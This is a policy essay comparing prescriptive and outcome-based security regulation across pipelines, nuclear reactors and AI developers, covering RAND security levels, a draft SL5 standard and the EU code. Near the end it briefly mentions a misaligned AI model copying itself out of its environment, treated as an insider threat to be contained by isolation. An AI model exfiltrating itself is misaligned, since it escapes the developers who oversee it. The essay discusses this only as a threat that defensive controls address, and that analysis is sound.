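An outcome rule can accommodate systems that its writers never thought of. For example, the American offshore regulator requires operators to keep the steel casing of a well centered in the hole so that the cement around it seals properly. Most operators do this with a bow-shaped spring, but the rule doesn't mention the spring, so operators can use a better device if they have one. Similar freedom would be useful for reactors, which have a lot of unusual equipment.

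Defenders of lists can reply that a list with alternative controls already provides this freedom, and that a required outcome may leave less choice than it seems to. The National Academies describe a federal limit on engine emissions that became almost 90 percent stricter in 2007. Manufacturers could in theory meet it however they liked, but most had to install catalytic converters because nothing else worked at the time. Likewise, if the DBT is demanding enough, it might be that only one network design would work. The outcome rule would still have the advantage that an operator could switch to a better design later without first asking the regulator to change the rule or grant an exception.

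Rules that set outcomes also go out of date more slowly than lists of controls. The card standard restricted how CGI scripts, an old kind of web program, could reach customers' data, but newer kinds of program could reach the same data. A rule against unauthorized access by any program would have covered those too. The 2010 text of NEI 08-09 could go out of date in the same way.

But an outcome rule stays current partly by leaving out details, which usually end up in guidance that also ages. And a list can change quickly if the people in charge of it are interested. Before opening its next draft for comment, the body behind the card standard had already fixed one of the problems that Stevens and colleagues reported. The researchers also tried to contact the IRS nine times in three months, but received only automated replies. So how current a list stays may depend as much on who maintains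 it as on its being a list. In the United States, when a regulation refers to an industry standard, the regulator also ordinarily has to amend the regulation before a newer version of the standard applies.

The argument about effort is stronger. An operator working from a list tends to spread work over everything it covers, while one required to meet an outcome can concentrate on the devices that an attacker could use to do serious harm. A plant that spends thousands of hours documenting why its minor devices lack passwords has less time for the major ones.

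However, an operator can concentrate on what matters only if it knows what that is. The National Academies point out that many different combinations of smaller failures can cause an industrial disaster, and that a regulator may be able to measure only some of these. Firms will then work on the ones it measures. If a regulator judged plants by how well they kept intruders out of their networks, the plants might secure their networks very well but neglect their service laptops. Even a well-meant outcome can be defined too narrowly. Rules that required child-resistant medicine packaging also led to packages that many adults struggled to open.

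Another objection, from the grid expert in *Compliance Cautions*, was that NERC applies fewer controls to smaller power producers, and he worried that attackers could use public information to find the facilities with the weakest requirements. This is a good argument against publishing that information, but it is less persuasive against applying fewer controls to a device that really is unimportant, because an attacker who breaks into it gains little unless it connects to a more important one.

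Finally, outcome rules leave responsibility with the operator. British and Norwegian offshore regulators keep their requirements short because they fear that operators who receive detailed instructions will stop thinking for themselves. After an attack, an operator that had promised to stop the attacker would have more to explain than one that had completed a list and could say it had done everything the regulator asked.

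A regulator can hold someone responsible for a result only if it can tell whether they achieved it. The National Academies cite the political scientist Peter May on New Zealand, which adopted flexible performance standards for buildings. Enforcement failed because the standards were so vague that officials had difficulty ensuring that buildings met them. Results are arguably harder to check in cyber security, because officials can inspect a building, but the relevant result at a reactor is what would happen if a capable attacker targeted it. If the regulator waited to punish the operator until a real attack succeeded, the harm would already be done.

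In practice, the regulator is likely to judge the operator's plan instead. The operator will then want to know what sort of plan the regulator will accept, and will welcome a ready-made one. This is roughly how a performance objective turned into a list of 147 controls in the nuclear industry. Similarly, the American pipeline regulator at first let operators design most of their own safety programs, but it has since added more detailed requirements, partly because operators found the original ones ambiguous.

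These problems do not make it a bad idea to set outcomes. Coglianese (2017), in *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards*, asks regulators to examine the likely effects of both performance standards and their alternatives under the conditions where they will apply. For a reactor, that comparison would have to include the cost of checking whether the outcome had been achieved. If nobody is willing to pay for realistic tests, operators will probably be able to satisfy a rule that requires them to stop an attacker by writing a document about how they would do it.

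### Pipelines and the change of 2022

American pipelines offer something close to a natural comparison, since one regulator switched from listing controls to setting outcomes within a year. In July 2021 the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which regulates pipeline security, issued Security Directive Pipeline-2021-02. According to the Department of Homeland Security's *Ratification of Security Directive* (2021), this required operators of critical pipelines to "Implement specified mitigation measures". TSA drew on guidelines from NIST and recommendations from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The department referred to CISA alerts about the DarkSide ransomware and about Chinese intrusions into gas pipelines between 2011 and 2013.

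A year later, TSA (2022) announced a revised directive based on performance-based measures, developed with "extensive input" from the industry and other federal agencies. The Department of Homeland Security's official notice described the new requirements a little more cautiously, as "more performance-based and less prescriptive" than the old ones. TSA's reasons were much like those above. In a statement quoted in CyberScoop's *TSA extends cyber requirements for pipeline owners*, it argued that operators could now choose the measures that best suited their systems but would still have to achieve the critical outcomes.

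The description "less prescriptive" is about right. An operator submits an implementation plan and, once TSA approves it, must carry out the measures in it (TSA, 2026). According to Dragos' *TSA Security Directive Pipeline-2021-02F* (2025), the plan must identify critical systems, segment networks, control access and provide for continuous monitoring. The operator must do all of these things but has a good deal of freedom in how it does them. Much of this is management-based, in the National Academies' terms.

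TSA's pipeline directive also closely resembles the nuclear arrangement, since both involve an objective, a plan and the regulator's approval. If a pipeline association wrote a template that TSA reliably approved, pipeline operators would have the same reasons to copy it that led reactor operators to copy theirs. Even without a template, operators may keep treating the directive as a checklist. BlastWave (2026), a security vendor, tells them that it is no longer one, but the same page sorts 18 of the directive's clauses by how much the company's product helps with each.

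The flexible version still involves a lot of paperwork. Operators must submit an assessment plan for approval every year. PolicyRisk's *Pipeline Cyber Checks Updated by TSA* reports TSA's estimate that about 100 operators spend a total of 80,231 hours a year on the information the agency collects from them, or about 800 hours each.

The outcome-based approach has lasted. According to BlastWave, the current version is Pipeline-2021-02G, in force from May 3, 2026, to May 2, 2027. The arrangement is still temporary, and TSA has repeatedly renewed it. Yet the agency already intended in 2022 to begin work on a formal regulation, according to Security Magazine's *TSA updates cybersecurity requirements for pipeline owners and operators*.

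It is much harder to say whether the change made pipelines more secure. TSA's explanation gives reasons to expect an improvement but does not measure one. Comparing the number of attacks before and after July 2022 would not settle the question, because the list was in force for only a year, it applied to a small number of operators, and the attackers changed. The operators had also spent that year working through the list, so the measures they had already installed may account for some of any later improvement.

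## Nuclear cyber rules that start from consequences

Pipeline operators had worked under listed measures for a year before TSA let them choose their own. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had fewer existing measures to account for when it wrote 10 CFR 73.110, because most of the reactors this cyber rule covers are still being designed. The rule applies to plants licensed under Part 53, the NRC's framework for new reactor designs, which was published on March 30, 2026. Regulatory Guide 5.96, *Establishing Cybersecurity Programs for Commercial Nuclear Plants* (2026), describes one way to comply.

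The older rule, 73.54, suits large water-cooled reactors, which need working equipment to stay cool. Newer designs vary much more. Some hold far less fuel or lose their heat without pumps, so an attack on their computers might be unable to release much radiation. The operator of such a plant could reasonably object to protecting a thousand devices against a large release that an attack couldn't cause. Part 53 operators may therefore choose between the two rules.

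### How the new rule differs from the old

The new rule keeps most of the old one's structure. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Technology-inclusive requirements for protection of digital computer and communication systems and networks*, the operator must still analyze its digital systems, implement security controls, maintain defense in depth and write a cyber security plan. For training staff, managing cyber risks and notifying the NRC of attacks, the new rule refers back to 73.54.

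| | 10 CFR 73.54 | 10 CFR 73.110 |
|---|---|---|
| Level of assurance | High | Reasonable |
| Attacker | Up to the DBT | Up to the DBT |
| Starting point | Systems behind safety, security and emergency functions | Two named consequences of an attack |
| Security controls | Required, but none specified | Required, but none specified, and scaled to the importance of each asset |
| Defense in depth | Detect, respond and recover | Detect, delay, respond and recover |
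| Analysis of what to protect | Stays at the plant, where inspectors can examine it | Forms part of the cyber security plan |

One of the named consequences is harm to the digital equipment that prevents a large release of radioactive material. A release is large if it would expose people outside the plant to more than the NRC's dose limits for design-basis accidents, the accidents that a plant's designers have to plan for. The other consequence is harm to the digital equipment that the plant needs for its physical security, such as intrusion detectors. The operator does not have to prevent an attack that could cause neither consequence, even if the attack might be very expensive for the plant's owner.

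It is unclear how much weaker "reasonable" assurance is than "high" assurance. The NRC's *Protection of Digital Computer and Communication Systems* (2021) uses both phrases, in consecutive replies to public comments, to describe what the older rule provides. The change in scope probably matters more than the change in wording.

Section 73.110 uses the word "commensurate" six times. It requires the operator to match its effort to the potential harm when it designs its program, picks its controls and decides how often to review them. Existing plants can already do some of this, mainly through NEI 13-10, the industry guidance that sorts devices by consequence. The new rule puts the principle into the regulation itself.

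The last row of the table may be the most important. Under 73.110, the plan must include the analysis, and the applicant submits the plan with its license application. The NRC must therefore decide before the plant starts running whether it believes the argument. Supporting technical information can still stay at the site.

### What the industry had asked for

NEI's 2014 petition was an earlier attempt to make the rules start from consequences. It would have limited 73.54 to equipment connected with core damage, spent fuel sabotage or an emergency shutdown. Of the 19 comments the NRC received, 15 supported the petition and two opposed it.

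Most of the supporters complained about wasted effort. One wrote that inspectors had treated backup valve position indicators as CDAs, which added hundreds of devices to the program without making the plant safer. The NRC conceded that its 2009 cost estimate had been too low, because plants had identified far more CDAs than it expected. But it attributed this to operators' caution rather than the rule's wording, and expected better guidance to reduce the numbers. It also wrote that a plant need not add controls to a device if a site analysis shows that existing controls protect it.

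NEI also argued that the NRC had added the language on scope after the public had commented on the 2006 draft, leaving no chance to object. The NRC replied that the draft had already covered computers whose compromise would harm safety, security or emergency preparedness, and that the final text only made this clearer.

The two opponents argued that attacks on equipment outside NEI's narrower scope could still contribute to a meltdown. One of them also warned against relying on isolation, because a well-meaning employee could connect an infected drive to an isolated system. The NRC generally agreed with the opponents about the scope and concluded that granting the petition would increase the risk from cyber attacks.

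The newer rule, 73.110, gives NEI part of what it wanted, at least for new reactors. A plant can leave a device unprotected once it has shown that an attack on the device could not contribute to either consequence. In one respect the rule is narrower than NEI's petition. NEI would have kept protection for equipment whose failure causes an emergency shutdown, but an attack that only shuts a reactor down safely would not normally cause either consequence.

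The NRC kept its main reason for denying the petition, which was that a device can contribute to sabotage indirectly. Regulatory Guide 5.96 covers, for example, a computer that scans portable drives for malicious software before staff use them on more important equipment. Emergency systems also remain within the rule's scope, but the operator can classify one as noncritical if the emergency plan provides another way to do the same job and a single cyber attack could not disable both.

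### Whether the design prevents the harm

The guide's method has up to three tiers of analysis. The operator can stop at the first tier that shows no cyber attack could cause either of the named consequences.

The first tier concerns the plant as a whole. The operator starts with its existing safety and security studies and adds what an attacker could do through the plant's computers, such as causing a loss of control over the nuclear reaction, bursting a pipe, starting a fire, or disabling the detectors that would reveal an intruder. The operator must also look for accidents that only an attacker could cause, which an ordinary safety study might leave out. It must assume that an attack succeeds as soon as the attacker gets access.

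Suppose a new reactor has a digital controller that opens a valve to let water into a backup cooling system. An attacker could keep the valve shut when the plant needs the water, or open it while the reactor is running. In a small reactor, air rising past the reactor vessel might remove enough heat even with the valve shut. If the valve were open, a narrow pipe might let in too little water to do harm. If the operator can support both claims with modeling or tests, it does not have to analyze the controller further.

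This is unusually good evidence of security because even a highly skilled attacker can't use software to stop warm air from rising. Control lists and test attacks leave open whether a better attacker would have succeeded.

If the design does not prevent the harm, the operator can change the design, for instance by widening the air duct. Otherwise, the operator can, in the guide's words, "accept the risk" and apply further cyber security measures. The phrase is a little misleading, since the operator still has to deal with the risk in the next tier.

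A plant that needs only the first tier can have a much smaller cyber security program. In one passage of its guide, the NRC limits the program to checking modifications, training staff, managing cyber risks, reviewing the plan and keeping records. Elsewhere in the guide, it adds supply chain controls and monitoring of the design features on which the analysis relies. These additions make sense because an attacker can sometimes reach equipment that contains no computer. In the guide's example, someone tampers with a digital calibration tool before it reaches the plant, and the tool then miscalibrates an analog system. In its petition, NEI had included hand-held calibration tools among the devices it dismissed as irrelevant to sabotage.

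### Whether the plant can deny access

If the reactor is larger and air cannot remove enough heat, the plant needs the valve. In the second tier, the operator works out how an attacker could reach the controller. The attack pathways are the same five that NEI uses for existing plants, although the guide deals with the supply chain separately. The operator must still assume that anyone who gets access can do whatever the accident scenario requires.

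Under the guide, a defense counts at this stage only if it denies access without any action by staff or by a digital system. Examples include a ban on wireless equipment, putting the controller somewhere an attacker can never reach, and a data diode, a device that lets information out of a network but not in. Antivirus software doesn't count, because it is a digital system that has to recognize the attack.

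The hypothetical controller has no radio, sends its readings out through a data diode, and sits in a room that nobody can enter while the reactor is running. These protections would be enough if the reactor never stopped, but technicians enter the room during refueling outages and connect a laptop to the controller. This opens the portable-device pathway, so the operator has to go on to the third tier.

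A plant that closes every pathway can stop the analysis here, but it still needs a basic program and supply chain protections.

### Which controls remain

In the third tier, the operator writes out the attack step by step, and can use a public framework such as MITRE ATT&CK, which catalogs techniques that attackers have used. In the valve example, the attacker might infect the laptop through a software update and wait for a technician to connect it. The malicious code would change the setting that opens the valve, and nobody would notice until the plant needed the water.

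The operator then looks for controls that interrupt this sequence. It could reserve the laptop for this one task, scan it before each use, and compare the controller's settings with a trusted copy afterwards. It could also test the valve before restarting the reactor.

The operator also has to consider how much time it would have to respond to an attack. If an attack can cause an accident directly, there may be little time, so the plant needs strong protection. If the attack does harm only after something else goes wrong, the operator may have months to find it. A backup cooling valve that an attacker has disabled, for example, does no harm until the cooling is needed, so regular valve tests are a valuable defense. An attack that opens the valve at the wrong moment leaves no time for a test to catch it, and the operator should analyze it separately.

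Finally, the operator can sort its systems into "most critical", "least critical" and "noncritical". The valve controller would probably be most critical, since nothing else can do its job. If the plant had an independent way to cool the reactor, the operator could argue for a lower category.

### The list comes back

Regulatory Guide 5.96 does not contain its own list of controls. In the third tier, the operator can use the lists in the older Regulatory Guide 5.71 or in NEI 08-09, a NIST catalog, or one of several international standards. It can also write its own catalog, but then it should show that the catalog protects at least as well as Regulatory Guide 5.71.

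The plan template in the newer guide depends on the list even more. It includes a form on which the operator records a decision about every control in the appendices to Regulatory Guide 5.71, and the effort depends on the category of the system:

| Category | Controls | Measures used instead of a listed control |
|---|---|---|
| Most critical | Those needed to protect the system from every attack pathway | Must reduce the risk at least as much as the listed control |
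| Least critical | A justified selection, but always including those for detection and delay | The operator records them, without further analysis |
| Noncritical | Optional | No record needed |

For the most critical systems, this is much like the work existing plants do. The main difference is that the operator must justify including a control as well as leaving one out. The operator should identify which step in the attack the control affects, how much that step matters, and what the control would change.

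This makes it harder to fill in the form without thinking about an attacker. For the valve controller, "we scan the laptop because the procedure requires it" would be a poor answer, while "scanning may catch the malicious code before the technician connects the laptop" would be a reasonable one. However, an industry template could eventually supply answers like the second one.

The guide also says that the operator should use the attack sequences to design tests, check that the controls stop every sequence that could lead to one of the named consequences, and show the NRC the results on request. This is a step toward stronger evidence, because the NRC treats a simulated attack on an existing plant's virtual network as optional. But the guide derives the sequences from publicly disclosed attacks, so a plant could pass all its tests and still be unprepared for a capable attacker who uses an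 unpublished method.

### The NRC's worked examples

The guide's appendices apply parts of the method to an imaginary gas-cooled reactor, which uses helium to carry heat away from the fuel. In one example, an attacker makes the control system read the steam temperature as lower than it is. The control system responds by pumping helium through the reactor faster, to carry more heat to the steam. This cools the fuel, which speeds up the nuclear reaction and raises the reactor's power without any demand for more electricity.

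In this example, the controller works as its designers intended, but with false information. An analysis that considered only whether each device works or has failed would miss the attack.

The NRC suggests limiting how quickly the helium flow can change, which would give an operator or another system time to react. It also suggests adding a separate protection system, such as one that shuts the reactor down. Neither measure keeps the attacker out of the controller, so the example continues to the second tier.

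There the NRC considers an attacker who exploits a small helium leak. It examines four functions that would help the plant deal with the leak and concludes that the attacker could not reach one of them, the automatic shutdown. The shutdown controller has no wireless link, sits behind a data diode and is in a locked compartment. The NRC judges the lock sufficient because breaking in would take longer than the time between the leak and the shutdown.

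This reasoning works only if the attacker starts after the leak. Somebody who had altered the controller during an earlier refueling outage would not be short of time. The example leaves out the supply chain and covers only an operating plant, although the guide requires a real analysis to include outages. A locked compartment also seems to fall short of the guide's standard for the second tier, since someone has to look after the key. The example is only an illustration, but it shows how much an analysis can depend on the assumed timing of the attack.

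Another example concerns physical security against fuel theft. Some of the imaginary plant's sensors are analog, so a cyber attack can't switch them all off, and security staff on site would notice an explosion. The fuel's bulk also provides some protection. The fuel comes in balls about the size of a tennis ball, and thieves would need to remove 29 large drums of them to get the amount of uranium that the example considers. The NRC estimates that loading the drums would delay the thieves by about six minutes if the plant keeps no equipment nearby that could move them quickly. The fuel's bulk is therefore part of the plant's cyber defense, because it gives guards time to respond even if the attackers have disabled some of the alarms.

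### Offering the rule to other reactors

Less than three months after publishing Part 53, the NRC proposed in draft guide DG-5103, *Establishing Risk-Informed and Technology-Inclusive Cybersecurity Programs for Commercial Nuclear Plants* (2026), to make the method in 73.110 available to plants licensed under Parts 50 and 52, the older licensing routes. Each plant would measure a release against the dose limits in its own part of the regulations.

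The proposal implements an executive order that President Trump signed in May 2025. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the order directs the agency to revise its security rules to "reduce unnecessary burdens and be responsive to credible risks". As of July 16, 2026, the comment period was open and the Code of Federal Regulations still limited 73.110 to Part 53.

The draft guide refers to both license applicants and license holders. Since every successful applicant becomes a holder, this wording doesn't settle whether an existing plant could switch. Its operator might not want to anyway, because switching would require a new analysis and a new plan. A large water-cooled reactor also needs a lot of working equipment to remove heat after a shutdown. The first tier would probably not eliminate much of that equipment, so the plant would end up in the third tier with the familiar list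 of controls. The option is likely to be most useful to developers of small water-cooled reactors that can cool themselves, who might prefer the older licensing routes for other reasons.

The NRC made the proposal before it could have learned much from applying 73.110. Three months is too short to design a plant around the rule, let alone to operate one and see whether the analysis holds up. The case for extending the rule therefore rests on the same kind of reasoning as the case for writing it, not on operating experience.

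### Who judges the analysis

Under the newer method, an operator and an inspector can disagree about whether an accident is possible, how an attacker would get in and which attacks are credible. These are better things to argue about than whether a control is in place, which is what they can dispute under a list, but the arguments are harder to settle.

The most consequential mistake would be to dismiss, in the first tier, a scenario that could really happen. The NRC argues that the separate tiers provide some independence, so an error in one is less likely to leave the plant with an ineffective program. That is true of scenarios that reach more than one tier, but the operator can stop as soon as the analysis in one tier is reassuring, without examining the scenario in later tiers. If a plant dismisses 200 scenarios in the first tier and is right about 99 percent of them, it will have wrongly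 dismissed two.

Existing safety studies are a sensible place to start, but they can encourage this kind of mistake. A study of accidental failures may treat the simultaneous failure of two backup pumps as extremely unlikely. But if both pumps run the same software, an attacker may be able to stop both as easily as one. The guide requires the operator to identify measurements and other features that several functions share, but whether the operator has found them all is a matter of judgment.

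The operator also does not have to consider cyber attacks combined with physical tampering or explosives in this analysis. The NRC leaves those to the plant's physical security program, although the DBT covers both explosives and help from insiders. An operator might show that a mechanical valve protects the plant from any cyber attack, and separately that losing the valve would be tolerable if the computers were working. Someone would still have to analyze what happens if an attacker disables both the valve and the computers on the same day.

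The guide also restores some of the discretion over unlikely attacks that the NRC removed when it adapted the federal framework for existing reactors. Its risk analysis includes how likely something is to go wrong, and operators choose controls partly by a "qualitative assessment" of how much harder each one would make an attack. They cannot use this to dismiss an attacker who has access, because the first two tiers assume the attacker succeeds. But in the third tier, two competent engineers could easily disagree about whether a control makes enough of a difference.

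To judge all this, the regulator needs people who understand reactor physics, radiation doses and hacking, or at least specialists in each who talk to one another. The NRC is stronger on the first two, because it has always had to review safety calculations. It is weaker on hacking, since a third of its cyber inspectors were new to the work at the time of the inspector general's audit.

The NRC's fuel theft example contains an arithmetic error, which shows that even a careful reviewer can miss a simple mistake. The NRC calculates the volume of a ball 60 millimeters across, treating it as a cube, and gets 0.00216 cubic meters. The correct figure is 0.000216, a tenth as much. The error doesn't affect the number of drums, which the NRC works out from the weight of uranium in each. But in a real application, an error of this size could determine whether a scenario gets further analysis, and the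 reviewer would have to find it among hundreds of pages.

After the NRC accepts the analysis, the operator still has to check that each later modification does not undermine the original conclusion. This matters most at the plants with the smallest cyber programs. If the owner of the small reactor later raised its power, rising air might no longer be enough to cool it. The valve controller that nobody had needed to protect would then be important, and staff might already have spent ten years connecting it to any available laptop.

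## Security requirements for AI developers: which list controls and which name an attacker

Cyber attacks on a reactor are dangerous mainly because they can make equipment behave wrongly. A company that develops AI models has to worry about sabotage too, but one of the worst attacks on it would copy a file and leave everything working.

The file contains the model's weights, the numbers that a model learns during training and that encode its abilities. *Securing AI Model Weights*, by the research organization RAND (2024), cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who has the weights can skip that expense, and RAND put the cost of running such a model at less than half a cent for about 750 words. The thief also needs the model's architecture, the structure it had before training, but might be able to infer it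 from the weights. Once the weights are stolen, the developer can no longer monitor or restrict what the thief does with the model. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly.

The weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, so a company has some chance of noticing or blocking an attempt to copy them. Training code and research know-how are harder to protect. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) points out that a few lines of code, a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can give away a valuable technique. Developers also have to protect the internal systems on which they train and run models, because an intruder there could reach the weights or tamper with the training data.

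Several organizations have written security requirements or advice for AI developers. For each document, it is useful to ask whether it names an attacker, whether it lists controls, whether a company may use alternatives, and whether anyone outside the company has to verify the result.

RAND's 2024 report introduced five security levels, each defined by the attacker that a company should be able to stop. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a first draft of a standard for the highest level, published on behalf of the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit group. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is part of the 2025 General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can follow to comply with parts of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* is a project to adapt to AI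 the federal catalog that supplied most of the nuclear controls.

| Document | Names an attacker? | Lists controls? | Allows alternatives? | Requires outside verification? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND's security levels | Yes, one category of attacker per level | Yes, for each level | Readers can adapt the levels to their own threats | No, the report is research and binds nobody |
| Draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues | Yes, the most capable states | Yes, a partial list so far | The company chooses some settings | The company's own security chief accredits its facilities |
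| European Commission's code | The developer must name its own | Yes, under 25 objectives | Yes, if they achieve the same objective | Developers report to a regulator, but need outside security reviews only in some cases |
| NIST's overlays | No, NIST sorts them by use | Yes, but still in preparation | Yes, because use is optional | No |

None of the four documents is binding in itself, although the European one helps developers comply with a law that is.

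### From an attacker to a list

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* sorts offensive cyber operations into five categories by resources and skill, each with all the capacities of the ones below it. It defines Security Level 1 (SL1) as the security a system needs against the weakest category, and so on up to SL5. *Security*, a talk on protecting data centers and weights, gives a rough guide to the scale. A company at SL1 can fend off amateurs, one at SL3 can deal with cybercrime syndicates or insiders, and one at SL5 can cope with being a priority target of a government.

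RAND next compiled 38 ways to steal weights, including password cracking, bribery, wiretaps, armed break-ins and military takeover. It looked for evidence that each method had worked in a real attack. Where it found none, it kept the method only if most of the experts who commented thought the method likely to emerge soon, or if several of them knew of cases that had not become public. It interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at leading AI companies and six people who worked on information security for the government.

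The experts helped score how feasible each method was for each category of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). RAND used the scores to assign security measures to levels, generally putting measures against a method in the lowest level whose attackers score above 1 for it. For example, if a certain kind of eavesdropping scored 1 for the three weakest categories, 2 for the next and 4 for the strongest, measures against it would first appear at SL4. RAND found eight methods that were probably infeasible for the three weakest categories but feasible for at least one of the other two.

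RAND states which attackers a measure is needed against, though its answer is open to argument. The public account of how the NRC compiled its nuclear list has no comparable step.

RAND's scores are not strict averages, because some experts gave ranges or comments instead of numbers, and RAND rejected opinions that contradicted known cases. The experts disagreed most about the two strongest categories of attacker, on which the two highest levels depend. RAND suspects that its assessments tend to underestimate the threat, partly because capable attackers often go undetected for years. Many of the national security experts it interviewed said that most of the major state operations they knew of had never become public.

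A score of 1 also leaves a small chance that an attack will succeed. Each score describes a single operation, and as RAND notes, the chance that at least one will succeed grows with the number of attempts. If a method worked 2 percent of the time, the chance of at least one success in 50 independent attempts would be about 64 percent (1 − 0.98^50).

Finally, the rule based on scores was only a starting point. RAND adjusted the levels over several rounds of consultation to account for interactions between measures and for defense in depth. Its method did not include testing a company that had implemented a given level against the corresponding attacker, so the levels are an informed prediction of what would stop each kind of attacker. Such predictions warrant caution because, as RAND notes, some organizations have suffered severe breaches despite investing heavily in security, including American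 intelligence agencies, Google, Microsoft and U.S. nuclear power plants.

RAND intended the levels partly as a common vocabulary for the companies' own promises. Anthropic had published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI had published a beta version of its Preparedness Framework that December. Both documents match a model's capabilities to safety requirements, including security. But each company has its own threat model and keeps some of the details private, often for good reasons. A policymaker learns very little from reading that a company has "strong" security. If the company claims to have reached SL3, the policymaker learns which attackers it thinks it can stop, though the claim may be false.

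### Planning for the strongest attacker

The SL5 Task Force began work in March 2025. Its participants include decision-makers from AI companies, national security leaders, data center operators and chip suppliers, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. The task force wants companies to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to reach SL5 within six months of deciding to do so. It does not expect them to operate at that level now. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, who led the work on RAND's original report, proposes a national effort to reach the same level.

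The draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues describes an operation comparable to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art, working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. A state supports them with its infrastructure and with access built up over decades. The public text of the nuclear DBT has no such detail, and reactor operators need not build defenses specifically against enemy governments, which are the main adversaries in the draft standard.

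The requirements themselves look much more familiar. The draft is an "overlay" on SP 800-53. It keeps NIST's controls and adds instructions for applying them. Thiergart and colleagues chose this format because high-security organizations already use SP 800-53 and because an overlay makes it easy to see what SL5 adds.

Some of the additions fill in blanks in NIST's controls, as the NRC did. One NIST control requires two people to approve certain sensitive commands and lets the organization choose which ones. The draft tells companies to concentrate on operations involving the weights of protected models or the encryption keys for them. For operations on weights, at least one of the two people must hold the company's highest internal clearance. Another NIST control requires double-door entrances, known as mantraps, at locations the organization chooses. The draft requires them at every entrance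 and exit of the areas that house the protected systems.

This first version covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as secure buildings, new chip features and a system for vetting staff. Later versions are supposed to add the rest, building on the controls that the U.S. government uses for classified systems. A company that completed the current list would have done only part of what SL5 requires.

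One of the listed measures limits what a thief can achieve even if the other defenses fail. The draft calls for keeping weights in "enclaves", which are isolated parts of a network that itself has no connection to the outside world. Each enclave sits in a single building, and a physical limit on its outgoing data rate slows extraction of the weights. If, for illustration, a model takes up two terabytes and the limit is one megabit per second, copying the whole model out would take about 185 days, however skilled the attacker is.

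The attacker in the draft has years, so a theft that takes six months could succeed if it went unnoticed. The company would therefore need to be confident of spotting the leak in time, or the limit would have to be lower. At a tenth of that rate, the theft would take about five years. The limit also creates a problem for companies that want to train one model in several data centers at once, which involves moving a lot of data between them. Under the draft, any transfer above the limit has to travel on encrypted physical media. Thiergart and colleagues accept that this might make such training infeasible, and ask readers for other solutions.

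The draft also identifies controls that would not stop the attacker it describes. It requires companies to screen all outside data for material designed to corrupt or manipulate their models, but it describes the best available defenses as "insufficient against sophisticated adversaries" and calls for them to fund research into better ones. According to the draft, current AI chips also have gaps, since Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on a separate processor for some of their protection and commercial threat models exclude physical attacks. Because the draft names an attacker, readers can tell that a company could follow some of these instructions perfectly and still lose its model.

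Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identify 44 ways to steal research know-how and propose five more security levels, again matched to RAND's five categories of attacker. Their main remedy is to divide the knowledge so that few people ever have all of it. At the two highest levels, companies might have to restrict remote work, travel and communication, and some measures could require government help. The report calls its framework "conditional rather than prescriptive" because it describes what a company would probably need to protect a given idea from a given attacker, but leaves the company to decide which ideas are worth protecting.

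This freedom makes sense for research, since many techniques are already public or soon will be. But two companies could follow the framework while protecting very different things. The nuclear rule leaves less room for this, because a plant has to protect every CDA.

### When the developer names the attacker

The European code is closer to becoming part of everyday regulation. Its security chapter covers only providers of the most advanced models, which the European Commission describes as small in number. The independent experts who led the drafting assumed there would be five to 15. The code is voluntary, and according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), a developer may comply with the law by other appropriate methods. American reactor operators have much the same choice with Regulatory Guide 5.71.

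The code requires each developer to define a "Security Goal" that specifies the attackers its security is meant to stop. These must include outsiders who do not work for a government, insiders and "other expected threat actors". The goal must also account for the current and likely future capabilities of the developer's models, since a more capable model is more attractive to steal.

This minimum does not name foreign governments. They could easily count as expected attackers, and a company with one of the world's most capable models would probably struggle to argue that no government wanted it. But the developer initially decides whether to count them, so two companies with similar models could name attackers of very different strength, which the DBT does not allow reactor operators to do.

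The European Commission's code also lists security measures, grouped under 25 objectives in five groups. Some are ordinary office security, such as filtering suspicious email, updating software and keeping the guest network separate from the work network. Others are specific to AI. The developer must keep a secure register of every device that stores unreleased weights, and encrypt the weights whenever it moves or stores them. It must also limit the number of people with direct access to the weights, check the backgrounds of those who could read or change them, and restrict how fast data can leave through the interfaces that staff and software use.

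The code treats the model as a possible insider. It requires developers to run models inside isolated environments, to reduce the risk that a model copies itself out, and to check training data for signs of tampering. The draft SL5 standard also describes a misaligned or compromised model as a kind of insider threat, but its first version contains no measures aimed specifically at that threat.

Developers must implement appropriate measures to meet the Security Goal, including those on the list. "Including" is probably the most important word in the provision, because it means that completing the list is not enough if the attacker named in the goal could still get through. The code thus combines a required outcome with a minimum list of controls. How much the outcome adds in practice depends on which attacker the company names, since the listed controls alone may be enough to stop a weak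 one.

Some of the obligations also vary with the consequences of a theft. Developers can phase in the required measures as a model becomes more capable. A model is exempt from the security commitment if anyone can download the weights of a more capable one, because there is little to gain from expensive protection when a thief could get a better model for free. The obligation also ends once the developer publishes the weights or securely deletes them.

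### Controls sorted by use

NIST will instead produce overlays for five situations: adapting and using generative AI, using and fine-tuning predictive AI, running a single AI agent, running several agents together, and developing AI. The last is the most relevant to companies such as OpenAI. NIST intends the overlays to protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information, and they will cover components such as training data and weights. NIST does not specify in its project description who might attack these components.

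The project changed its name on October 20, 2026, because an executive order of September 29 required federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence". The overlays for "AI systems" became overlays for "super intelligence systems". Their scope did not change and still includes ordinary chatbots and prediction software.

The overlays themselves have progressed more slowly. NIST had aimed to issue the first public draft early in the 2026 fiscal year, which began in October 2025, and to proceed one use case at a time. In January it released an annotated outline of the overlay on predictive AI. In late October the project page still listed only that outline and a concept paper from August 2025, so it is too early to say how demanding the controls for developers will be.

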